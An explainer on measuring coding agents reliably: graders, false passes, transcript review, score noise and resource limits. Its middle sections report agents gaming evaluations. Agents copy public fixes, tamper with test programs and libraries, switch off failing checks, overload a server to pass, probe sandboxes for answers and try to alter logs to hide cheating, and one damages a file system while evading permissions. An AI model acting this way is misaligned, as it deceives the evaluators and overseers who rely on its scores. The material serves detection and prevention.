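In an asynchronous run, it can be unclear which version of the model a score belongs to. *Miles v0.1* describes three ways to test a checkpoint. The first uses the GPUs that generate training rollouts, so it pauses new rollouts and tests whichever version those GPUs last received. The other two test a saved checkpoint while training continues, either on GPUs reserved for testing or on an outside service. With reserved GPUs, Miles first checks that every copy of the model has loaded the right version, since one outdated copy would mix two versions in the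 same score. If a result arrives several steps late, Miles records it under the step it measured. If a test fails to run, Miles marks it as skipped and gives the reason, so the failure does not appear as a drop in the model's ability.

The developer can rerun an old checkpoint to separate a change in the model from a change in the test system. Suppose Monday's checkpoint solves 60% of the 500 bugs on Monday, and Friday's solves 64% on Friday. If Monday's checkpoint solves 63% when rerun on Friday, about three of the four points came from the test system and about one from training. The two checkpoints should run side by side so that crowding affects both equally.

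Running the reference solutions takes less compute and can reveal broken tests or missing services. But those solutions do not need the harness's search tool or hundreds of turns, so they will still pass if someone has changed the tool or lowered the turn limit. An old checkpoint uses the whole system as the new one does, so running it is the better check after any update to the harness, the disk images or the machines.

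## Grading the work and catching false passes

Training rewards and checkpoint scores both depend on the grader's verdict. A false pass occurs when the grader accepts a run in which the agent did not do the work the task was meant to test. The agent may have submitted a wrong solution or copied a correct one.

### Four kinds of grader

| Grader | What it measures | Usual errors | How to calibrate it |
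|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Whether the code behaves as the tests expect | Rejects unusual correct solutions, accepts code that fails only in untested cases | Run correct, empty and half-finished solutions |
| Check of the final state | Whether the right file, record or service exists at the end | Accepts the right state when the agent reached it by a forbidden route | Reach the state by a forbidden route and see whether the check notices |
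| Model as judge | Whether the work or the transcript meets written criteria | Varies between runs, guesses when information is missing, can be misled by text in the work | Compare its verdicts with those of experts on the same runs |
| Human review | Whether an expert would accept the work | Slow and expensive, and experts disagree | Have several experts judge the same runs separately, including some whose answer is known |

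Tests measure only the behaviour that someone thought to test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) presents a repaired edition of SWE-Bench Pro from Scale AI and Reflection AI. One of the tasks it drops asked for a cache, which saves results for reuse, but the tests covered only how the cache handles errors. A cache that never saved or returned anything would have passed.

An agent can also fit its code to the tests without properly fixing the bug. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old transcripts for cheating and found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks this way. In one, the model switched off the check that was failing. A developer can catch some of this code by adding tests with different values that the agent never sees.

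Checking the final state suits tasks that an agent can complete in many ways, but it may not show how the agent reached that state. One of CAISI's benchmarks, an internal version of CVE-Bench, asks agents to exploit a particular vulnerability and cause a specific effect, such as making a server stop responding. Some models overloaded the server instead of exploiting the vulnerability, and the grader passed them because the server had stopped responding. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that at least 4.8% of runs on this benchmark ended in a false pass of this kind. State checks can also reject good work. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that, according to Anthropic, gave the user a better result than the expected one.

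A model can judge qualities that are hard to test with a program, such as whether a research report covers the question. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each criterion and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. The developer should then have experts label a sample of runs and count how often the judge accepts a false pass and how often it flags a valid one, because overall agreement can mislead. Suppose 50 of 1,000 passes are false. A judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time but catches none of the false passes. A judge that catches 90% of the false passes and wrongly flags 5% of the valid ones will flag 45 false passes and about 48 valid ones. This second judge can help choose which runs a person should read, but it should not fail runs by itself.

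Human reviewers need calibration too. When METR asked maintainers to review AI-written changes, it included the original human fixes to see how strictly they judged work their projects had already accepted. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers sent disagreements and uncertain cases for further review. People can also correct automated reviewers. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, engineers checked the 200 tasks that automated audits had flagged and rejected the flags on 45 of them.

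Anthropic advises using programs as graders where possible, models where necessary, and people mainly to validate the results. It also advises grading what the agent produced rather than the steps it took, since agents often find valid approaches that the designers did not expect. But a copied fix can look the same as an original one, so detecting copying requires a separate check of the transcript.

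### Keeping the grader and the answer out of reach

An agent that can change the grader can pass without solving the task. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the tests ran in the sandbox the agent had just used. The system restored the test files first, but not the programs that ran them. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could get full marks by tampering with one of those programs, without touching the source code. Some real agents altered the stored libraries that their code depended on. A patch does not show such changes, so a reviewer who reads only the patch will miss them.

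The repaired version grades the agent's patch in a fresh sandbox, as Amazon's system does, so any programs or libraries the agent tampered with stay in the old one. *AuraForge* (2026), which describes security tasks for training coding agents, uses a similar method and adds its security tests only for grading.

Developers should copy hidden tests in after the agent has stopped, rather than keep them in a folder that the agent is not supposed to open. The agent can still run the project's existing tests and write its own. Restoring test files also prevents false failures. In 44 runs on SWE-Bench Pro, agents had edited files that belonged to the hidden tests, and the system could not install the official versions.

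When the agent produces a running service rather than a patch, the grader should query the service from outside the sandbox, where the agent can't reach the grader.

The reference answer needs the same protection. CAISI found that a configuration file in one of its cybersecurity tasks contained the secret string that agents had to find. Agents can also find answers in earlier runs. An audit of an early version of *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing software documentation, found that 6% of runs had copied from other agents' earlier attempts because the agents shared a host.

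### Cursor's study of copied fixes

When a benchmark is built from old bugs, a model can often pass by looking up the fix, because many of the fixes are public. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, a company that sells coding models, measured this on SWE-Bench Pro. An auditing agent read the problem and full transcript for 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, without seeing which runs had passed. In 63% of the successful runs, it judged that the model had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out. Across all the runs, the model found the fix on the public web in 57% and in the repository's version history in 9%.

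Cursor then removed the version history before each run, restored it only for scoring, and blocked internet access except for downloading packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The score of Opus 4.6, an older model, fell by less than one point.

Opus 4.8 also often copied a fix when it did not need to. Its score of 87.1% is about 637 passes, and it copied the fix in about 401 of them (63%). If it had needed the copied fix for all 401, its score without access would have been about 32%. It scored 73.0%, so it must have been able to pass most of those tasks another way, either by solving them or by remembering the fix from training.

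The 73.0% is also inexact. Blocking the internet may lower a score because it also cuts off ordinary documentation, while package downloads may raise it because they can contain newer code that includes the fix. Cursor also used task images from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later history. It found that models tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping.

Copying can change which model scores higher. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark with more programming languages, Composer 2.5 scored 79.2% and Opus 4.6 scored 76.3% in the standard setup. With the restrictions, Composer 2.5 scored 71.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 76.1%.

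Cursor has a commercial interest in these comparisons because it competes with other companies' models and promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative. But its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, a result Cursor would not have wanted to invent.

In the closest independent replication, Dan and colleagues report that a frontier model, which they do not name, copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it had passed. When they blocked GitHub, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost passes equal 15.6% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, close to the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 lost in Cursor's study. They also cite another repair of the benchmark, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes, a difference too large to come from random variation between runs.

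Several other groups found the same kind of problem:

- The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, found in its own runs that agents could get fixes from the version history and the network. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that its repairs may not stop more powerful models.
- *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared eight models on 300 tasks before and after removing later history. No model scored higher afterwards, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points.
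- *GameLogicBench* (2026) ran five agent configurations with and without internet access on tasks drawn from public code. Four of them retrieved the original code, and all four scored higher with access.
- In the *DoGBench* audit, 31% of runs had retrieved the public record of the original change.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the setup. CAISI found only two cases in which a model passed a SWE-bench Verified task by looking up newer code, both with o3. With the network open, only 25 of 642 runs of Claude Opus 5 on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro downloaded the task's own repository. There is good evidence that open access can inflate scores, but Cursor's 63% does not apply to other models.

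In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 hard tasks from three large projects in a sandbox without the projects' later history or network access. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui's most serious category includes listing installed packages, which an engineer might do to investigate a build failure, so the count may include some honest work.

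### How training makes false passes more common

The reward does not show whether the agent copied a solution or worked it out. Suppose an agent copies the answer in 10% of its attempts at a hard task and passes every time it does, while its honest attempts pass 20% of the time. The average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

Copying earns 0.72 more than this average, while honest attempts earn 0.08 less, so the training algorithm makes copying more likely in later steps. On an easy task that honest attempts pass 90% of the time, the average is 0.91 and copying earns only 0.09 more. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, reduces this difference between the two tasks but does not eliminate it. Training therefore encourages copying most on tasks that are hard for the model, which fits the pattern Gui observed.

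Gui believes that models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers, but the experiment tested only finished models. OpenAI has evidence of such cheating during training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden original and comparing the outputs. The agent found a weakness that let it reach the original, copied it exactly and received a positive reward. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that this kind of cheating had risen over the runs that contributed to the incident. Most of it involved finding answers on public websites or in version history.

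OpenAI's review supports the idea that rewards reinforced the behaviour, but does not isolate their effect. The models were also becoming more capable during training, and OpenAI reports no comparison run in which cheating went unrewarded. The review relied on the models' written reasoning, so it could miss cheating that a model did not write about. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, though some still get through.

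During the cybersecurity evaluations, some agents also tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from the automated grader. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read, and that it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

Agents at DeepSeek searched their own sandboxes for leftover answers. According to Huang and colleagues, they also looked outside the sandboxes for existing versions of the code they had to write, including newer releases of software packages.

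DeepSeek added three kinds of permission to DSec:

- File permissions control which files the agent's programs can read or change, and protect the platform's logs.
- Socket permissions control which of the platform's internal components those programs can contact. A socket is a connection point through which programs exchange data.
- Network permissions list the domains and package mirrors that each task may use, and DSec blocks all other traffic. The list can change during a task, for example to allow package installation during setup and block it afterwards.

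The file and socket permissions apply even when the agent has administrator rights inside the sandbox, but they do not stop every attempt. One agent tried to get around the file permissions and damaged the file system so badly that it shut down. Huang and colleagues do not measure how much the controls reduced cheating. A rule that allows access to a whole package mirror may also let the agent download a later release that contains the fix. A developer could prevent this by running a mirror that offers only releases from before the fix.

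### How the scoring rule changed METR's result

Once reviewers have found cheating, they have to decide how to count it. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. The same set of runs gave three very different results:

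| How METR counted runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This keeps a model from gaining by cheating, but it may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to get past the grader. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed, in this case, all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for estimating a long time horizon.

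METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. A better solution is to close the loophole and rerun the tasks. Under METR's usual rule, Opus 4.8's score in Cursor's study would have been about 32%, but rerunning the tasks without access to the fixes gave 73.0%.

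### Reviewing transcripts for invalid runs

Developers should write the rules for reviewing runs before the first run. The rules should state which sources the agent may use, which actions make a run invalid, and how an invalid run affects the score. A developer that chooses the rules after seeing the results can pick the ones that give the score it prefers.

The next step is to choose which transcripts to read. A random sample of passes gives a fair estimate of how common cheating is, but it can miss rare cases. If 0.3% of passes are false, a random sample of 100 has a 74% chance of containing none. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends adding transcripts that look unusual, such as successes after very few steps and cases where a model solves hard tasks but fails easier ones. Some of the selected transcripts should be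 read in full, while for others the start and end may be enough.

Automated reviewers can then check every transcript. Searching for particular words takes little effort but misses behaviour that appears in other forms. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which three models read each transcript. The models get information about the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. Each model rates its confidence that the transcript shows cheating from 1 to 10 and lists the relevant message numbers. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5. CAISI deliberately began with reviewers that flagged too much, then used human checks to refine their instructions.

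CAISI tells its reviewers whether a run passed, because they had trouble working this out from the transcript. Cursor hid the result from its auditor. Hiding it is better when a reviewer is deciding whether an agent broke a rule, since a surprising pass might make the reviewer more suspicious. The developer can add the result afterwards to see whether the breach led to a pass.

People should confirm the automated reviewer's flags before anyone changes a score. They can start from the messages it cited, then read enough of the transcript to see what the agent did with the information. Their verdicts should go into a permanent set of examples for testing later versions of the reviewer. People also need to read some unflagged transcripts to estimate how many cases the reviewer misses.

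Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked models about their behaviour, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI treats its automated counts as lower bounds and reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes.

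The written rules could deal with each finding as follows:

| What the review finds | What happens to the run |
|---|---|
| The agent followed the rules | The score stands |
| The agent tried to break a rule, but the attempt could not affect the result | The score stands, and the developer reports the attempt |
| A breach led to the pass | The run counts as a failure, and the developer repairs the environment and reports a rerun separately |
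| The test system failed | The developer reruns the task, whatever the first result was |
| Reviewers disagree | Another person decides, and the developer reports how many cases remain unclear |

Attempted and successful cheating need separate entries because a failed attempt is evidence about a model's behaviour but doesn't invalidate its score. For instance, CAISI found models editing test files in SWE-bench Verified, but the system restored the files before grading, so the edits had no effect.

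Simple rules are easier to apply consistently, but they can fail honest runs. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans commands that display version history. If it cannot disable them for a particular agent, it fails any successful run that used one, even if the agent was reading an old change to understand the code. *FrogNano* (2026), on training a small coding model, instructs its judge to treat reading past changes as normal debugging and reading the future fix as a leak. The paper says that confusing the two is the most common cause of false accusations. Removing the later history before the run avoids the problem.

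### When looking up a solution is legitimate

Programmers often search for existing code, and an employer would usually be pleased if one found a working fix in five minutes. OpenAI acknowledges that finding shortcuts can be desirable, which makes the boundary "difficult to draw" in training. Jain also argues that some evaluations should allow broad access because they measure how well an agent uses the information around a project.

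Whether copying is acceptable depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If it uses old bugs to predict how well a model will handle new ones, retrieving the old fix makes the prediction worse, because nobody has written a fix for a new bug yet. If it measures how quickly an agent can resolve a known problem, retrieving the fix is part of the task.

The task therefore has to state what is allowed. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends stating every rule that the tester will enforce and no others. CAISI's earlier instructions for CVE-Bench prohibited agents from using any outside information, although its staff considered it reasonable to download the target program's source code. The new instructions allow that download but prohibit looking up analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it. They also count causing the required effect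 by another route as a failure. Clearer instructions also led the automated reviewers to raise fewer false flags.

Agents do not always follow stated rules. *AuraForge* tested 26 combinations of agents and models with the history and network available, and explicitly told them not to retrieve the reference solution. Some retrieved it anyway. In earlier trials, hiding only the changes that contained the solution had not worked, because agents used related changes elsewhere in the history. The developers therefore removed the history completely.

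Restrictions also block legitimate help, such as a page or image that a bug report links to. CAISI now runs coding evaluations fully offline, but allows package installation and selected websites in cybersecurity evaluations. For the leap-year bug, the instructions could let the agent read the project's history up to the bug report and install the listed packages, but forbid it to look for later versions of the library. The sandbox should enforce the same limits, with no later history on its disk and no later releases on its package mirror.

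## Measuring how much of a score is noise

Even after a developer has repaired a test's tasks and removed false passes, running the test again will usually give a different score. The gaps between models in benchmark rankings are often small enough for this to matter. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* ranking of 1 September 2026, the top three models scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so the first model was three tasks ahead of the second, which was one task ahead of the third.

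Scores can differ for four reasons that have nothing to do with the model's ability:

| Source | Effect on the score | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Another set of similar tasks would give a higher or lower score | Estimate it from how much results differ between tasks |
| The model's own randomness | The same task passes in one run and fails in the next | Repeat the same tasks under the same conditions |
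| Infrastructure errors | Usually lower it | Count them, and rerun the affected tasks |
| Resource limits | Change which solutions can work | Run the same model and tasks under several limits |

Adding tasks or repeating runs reduces the noise from task choice and the model's randomness, because high and low results average out. Infrastructure errors and resource limits mostly push the score in one direction, so repeating a faulty test gives a more precise score that is still wrong. The same is true of faulty tasks, such as the roughly 30% of SWE-Bench Pro that OpenAI considers broken.

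### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, each with two harnesses. They ran each combination at the temperature recommended by the model's developer and at temperature zero. Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. Each of the 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 rollouts.

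The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation, the typical distance of a run from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The standard deviation is more useful for planning a test because the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of runs.

Runs still differed at temperature zero. In theory the model always picks its most likely token at that setting, but the software that runs it rounds numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which requests it processes together, and this can change which token is most likely. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens about a bug in Django and then chose different words. In one run it searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole folder and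 fixed the bug.

Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the average score with one harness fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero, while the standard deviation stayed at 1.0. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an Anthropic guide to the statistics of model tests, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

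An average can hide how inconsistent an agent is. With the other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a typical attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

The inconsistency may be concentrated in some tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five repeated runs of one configuration on a benchmark with 32 tasks. The model passed 15 tasks every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Listing the tasks with mixed results helps a tester decide which transcripts to read first.

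Bjarnason and colleagues measured all the variation between runs together, so their figures include any variation caused by inconsistent tests or sandboxes. A tester can separate this from the agent's own variation by grading the same finished work again. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents make programs faster, includes such a check on programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Timing the same programs again changed a run's score by about 1.5 points, while independent runs of the agent had standard deviations of 2.5 to 4.4 points. Ten submissions also switched between correct and incorrect, although their code was unchanged.

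The machine a test runs on can affect the score as much as the timing. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed the reference solutions of three performance-optimization benchmarks on several machines. In each benchmark, some solutions that should have made a program faster made it slower in at least one replay.

### Calculating the error

Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

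variance = B / n + W / (n × k)

Here n is the number of tasks and k is the number of runs of each task. B is the between-task variance, which measures how much the model's chance of success differs across tasks. W is the within-task variance, which measures how much results differ when the model repeats a task. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. The true score lies within about two standard errors of the measured one 95% of the time.

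The first term drops out when the developer wants to know only how the model does on these particular tasks, as when a team asks whether Friday's checkpoint solves more of its 500 bugs than Monday's did. If the score is supposed to predict performance on other bugs, the term has to stay, because a different sample of 500 would have given a different result. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, calls the narrower quantity "benchmark accuracy" and the broader one "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

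When each task has a single pass-or-fail result, B and W add up to p × (1 − p), where p is the score. The calculation then needs only the score and the number of tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and a model that scores 80% on it in one run has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, and a model that scores 60% on it has a standard error of

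√(0.6 × 0.4 / 89) = 0.052, or 5.2 points.

The 95% interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5% in the first case and from about 50% to 70% in the second.

Extra runs reduce only the second term of the formula. In the randomness study, a model called Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with one harness, and its runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. W is therefore about 500 × 0.011² = 0.06. Since p × (1 − p) is 0.23, B is about 0.17. Additional runs would change the standard error as follows:

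| Runs of each task | Error for similar new tasks | Error for these 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.9 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 1.9 points | 0.3 points |
| Unlimited | 1.9 points | 0 |

Even unlimited runs would reduce the error for new tasks by only about 14%. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found the same figure for their median model in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They gave 16 models 99 programming puzzles and ran each puzzle five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the puzzles, so repeating the runs could remove little noise. They tested single replies at a low temperature, and some agents' results vary more between runs. By the same calculation, unlimited runs could reduce the error by about 29% for DeepSWE-preview with the harness on which it scored 34.4%.

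Zhou and colleagues also warn against treating five runs of 99 puzzles as 495 independent results. Doing so made the intervals about half the correct width for new puzzles and about twice the correct width for the original 99. With correct intervals for new puzzles, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking were too close to tell apart.

New tasks reduce both terms, but they are expensive to build. Zhou and colleagues give the most efficient number of runs as

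k = √((W / B) × (cost of building a task / cost of one run))

If building a task costs 100 times as much as running it once, the Devstral-2 figures give a k of about 6, meaning about six runs of each task. If building a task costs only three times as much, one run of each is enough, and the rest of the budget should go to new tasks.

These formulas all assume that the tasks are unrelated. In one reading test with many questions about the same passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. If a model does unusually well or badly on one of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of 1.8 points is too small.

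Some published margins of error don't account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists its top two entries at 83.4% ± 2.2 and 83.1% ± 2.0. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticizes Terminal-Bench's intervals for covering only differences between runs. If ± 2.2 is a 95% interval of this kind, based on five runs of each task, an interval that also covered the choice of tasks from a pool of similar ones would be about ± 6.

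### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, the comparison is more precise than their separate errors suggest. Neither model can get an easier set, and models tend to find the same tasks hard. The standard error of the difference between models A and B is

√(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B))

SE is each model's standard error, and r is the correlation between the models' task-by-task results. If the models attempt different tasks, r is zero and the last term disappears.

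Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 tasks (80%) and model B solves 410 (82%). If the models were tested on different samples of tasks, the 2-point difference would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. If they were tested on the same tasks, a tester can count the tasks that only one model solved. Suppose both solve 365 tasks, A alone solves 35 and B alone solves 45. Only the 80 tasks solved by one model affect the difference, which lowers the standard error to about √80 / 500, or 1.8 points. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from −1.5 to +5.5 points, so B may still be no better than A.

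In this example, the error of the difference is about the same as the error of one model's score. Wang found that this holds for most pairs of models on many benchmarks, so it is a useful rule when only the scores are available.

Repeated runs help more with a comparison than with a single score. If the same tasks are hard for both models, most of the between-task variance cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. The remaining noise comes mainly from the models' randomness, which extra runs reduce. Wang compared two series of checkpoints, trained from the same starting point, on SWE-bench Verified. The error from the choice of tasks was only about one-sixth as large as the error from randomness. With one result per task, the two series differed by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

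If models A and B had the same ratio, running each nine times would cut the standard error of the difference between their scores from 1.8 points to about 0.7, so a 2-point lead would be about three standard errors. The tasks that are hard for each model are likely to differ more when the models come from different developers, so more of the error would remain.

Bjarnason and colleagues also recommend nine runs per model to detect a 2-point difference. Their calculation assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs per model, or 18,000 rollouts on SWE-bench Verified. The calculation covers only variation between runs, so it applies to the benchmark's tasks and not to new ones.

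### Anthropic's experiment with resource limits

*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment Anthropic ran after finding that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of the benchmark's tasks were failing because of container errors mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

The cause was how Anthropic's system applied the benchmark's resource limits. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. A container system reserves some memory for each container, called the guaranteed allocation, and kills the container if its memory use reaches a kill limit. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount. If a task's recommendation was 2 GB and a compiler briefly needed 2.1 GB, the system would kill the container even if the machine had plenty of free memory. The official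 leaderboard used a more lenient system that allowed such peaks.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit at all. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. The main results came from three of the settings:

| Resource setting | Infrastructure errors | Change in score from strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
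| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the limits had no effect on the score.

Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. Scores barely changed because, according to Anthropic, most of the agents that crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. The extra resources may still have affected scores, which differed by just under 2 points in this range. A real effect of that size is hard to distinguish from chance on 89 tasks.

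Beyond three times the recommended amount, extra resources made the tasks easier. From that level to no limit, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, those attempts would account for less than half of the rise. The rest must have come from agents using the extra resources for solutions that had not worked before.

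One task, fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, shows how this happens. Some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. A tight limit therefore favours models that can work with few resources, while a generous one favours models that make good use of large tools. Both are reasonable to test, but a score is hard to interpret unless the developer states which limit applied.

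Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed allocation and the kill limit separately for each task. The gap between them should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but narrow enough that scores at the two settings do not differ by more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition. According to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a third-party summary, Anthropic later used this limit to test Claude Mythos Preview. If a test is noisy, the difference in scores can fall within the noise even when the settings do affect them, so the developer needs enough runs to detect a difference that would matter.

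The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Several of Anthropic's models showed an effect in the same direction, but the company has not rigorously tested other developers' models. It also noticed, but did not measure, that scores changed with the time of day, probably because the service that runs the model responds more slowly when it is busy. Crowding on shared machines can have a similar effect.

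In May 2026, Terminal-Bench's maintainers announced repairs to 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Eight had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably, and nine depended on outside software that had changed since the benchmark was built. With all the repairs, the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness improved by 12.1%. For version 4.0, the maintainers used Anthropic's method to choose limits that did not affect the results, and gave every task eight hours. According to Terminal-Bench, frontier models now rarely or never run out of time, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did.

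### How the harness and the model's provider change a score

Epoch AI considers the harness the most important choice in setting up a test of agents. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness altered the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. The difference was larger in the randomness study, where Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with one harness and 34.9% with the other, a gap far too large to come from randomness.

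A different harness can also reverse a ranking. On τ-bench Retail, in which agents handle customer-service requests, GPT-4o originally scored 61.2% and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo 20.0%. In the common harness of *UniACE*, GPT-4o scored 28.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 55.7%. Neither ranking shows which model was better in general. In the records, GPT-4o's longer replies seem to have more often delayed its commands or failed to fit the required format. Current models may be less sensitive to such details.

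Epoch AI suggests using one standard harness to compare models, and a leading product such as Claude Code to find out what a model can do at its best. A developer who adapts the harness to each model can raise benchmark scores without making the models more useful elsewhere.

A model's score can also depend on which company runs it, especially for open models, which many providers offer. Epoch AI sent the same science questions to several open models through different providers. Some providers cut replies short or refused requests because of traffic limits. One ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, so all three settings gave the same score. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed, because it was comparing providers. For its public benchmark results, it normally resolves all errors before reporting a score.

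The way a program sends requests to a model can change the model's score. Minimax, a Chinese AI developer, reported a difference of 23 points on tau-bench between its own interface and a widely used standard one. Smaller differences may be noise. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model on a 198-question test, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant.

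Scores on the same benchmark can also cover different tasks. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for GPT-5, as it had for o3 and o4-mini. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models. Epoch AI uses 484, because the other 16 do not run reliably on its system, and expects the effect on scores to be negligible. Readers can check the effect of leaving tasks out only if the developer names them. They can then compare two models on the tasks both attempted.

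### What to fix, repeat and publish

When comparing two models, the developer should keep everything else the same: the tasks and their disk images, the harness, the tools, the time limits, and both resource settings. As with checkpoints, the two models should run side by side on the same kind of machine. If they need different providers, the developer should first check that each provider returns complete replies and follows the settings.

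The developer can then run every task two or three times. Zhou and colleagues recommend this trial because a single run can't separate B from W. The trial shows how many more runs the comparison needs, or whether new tasks would help more. Anthropic advises spreading runs over several days, so that a temporary problem on one day doesn't affect the whole result. Within a run, only an infrastructure error justifies a retry.

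Harder tasks can also make a difference between models easier to see. According to Terminal-Bench, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were 4.9 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where both solved most of the tasks, but 12.7 points apart on the harder version 3.0.

A published score should come with:

- the number of tasks, the number of runs of each task, and the names of any tasks left out
- the result of every attempt, so that others can compare models task by task
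- the standard error, with a statement of whether it covers the choice of tasks
- the number of infrastructure errors and how they affected the score
- the versions of the benchmark and harness, the model's settings and the provider
- the guaranteed allocation, the kill limit, the time limit and the type of machine

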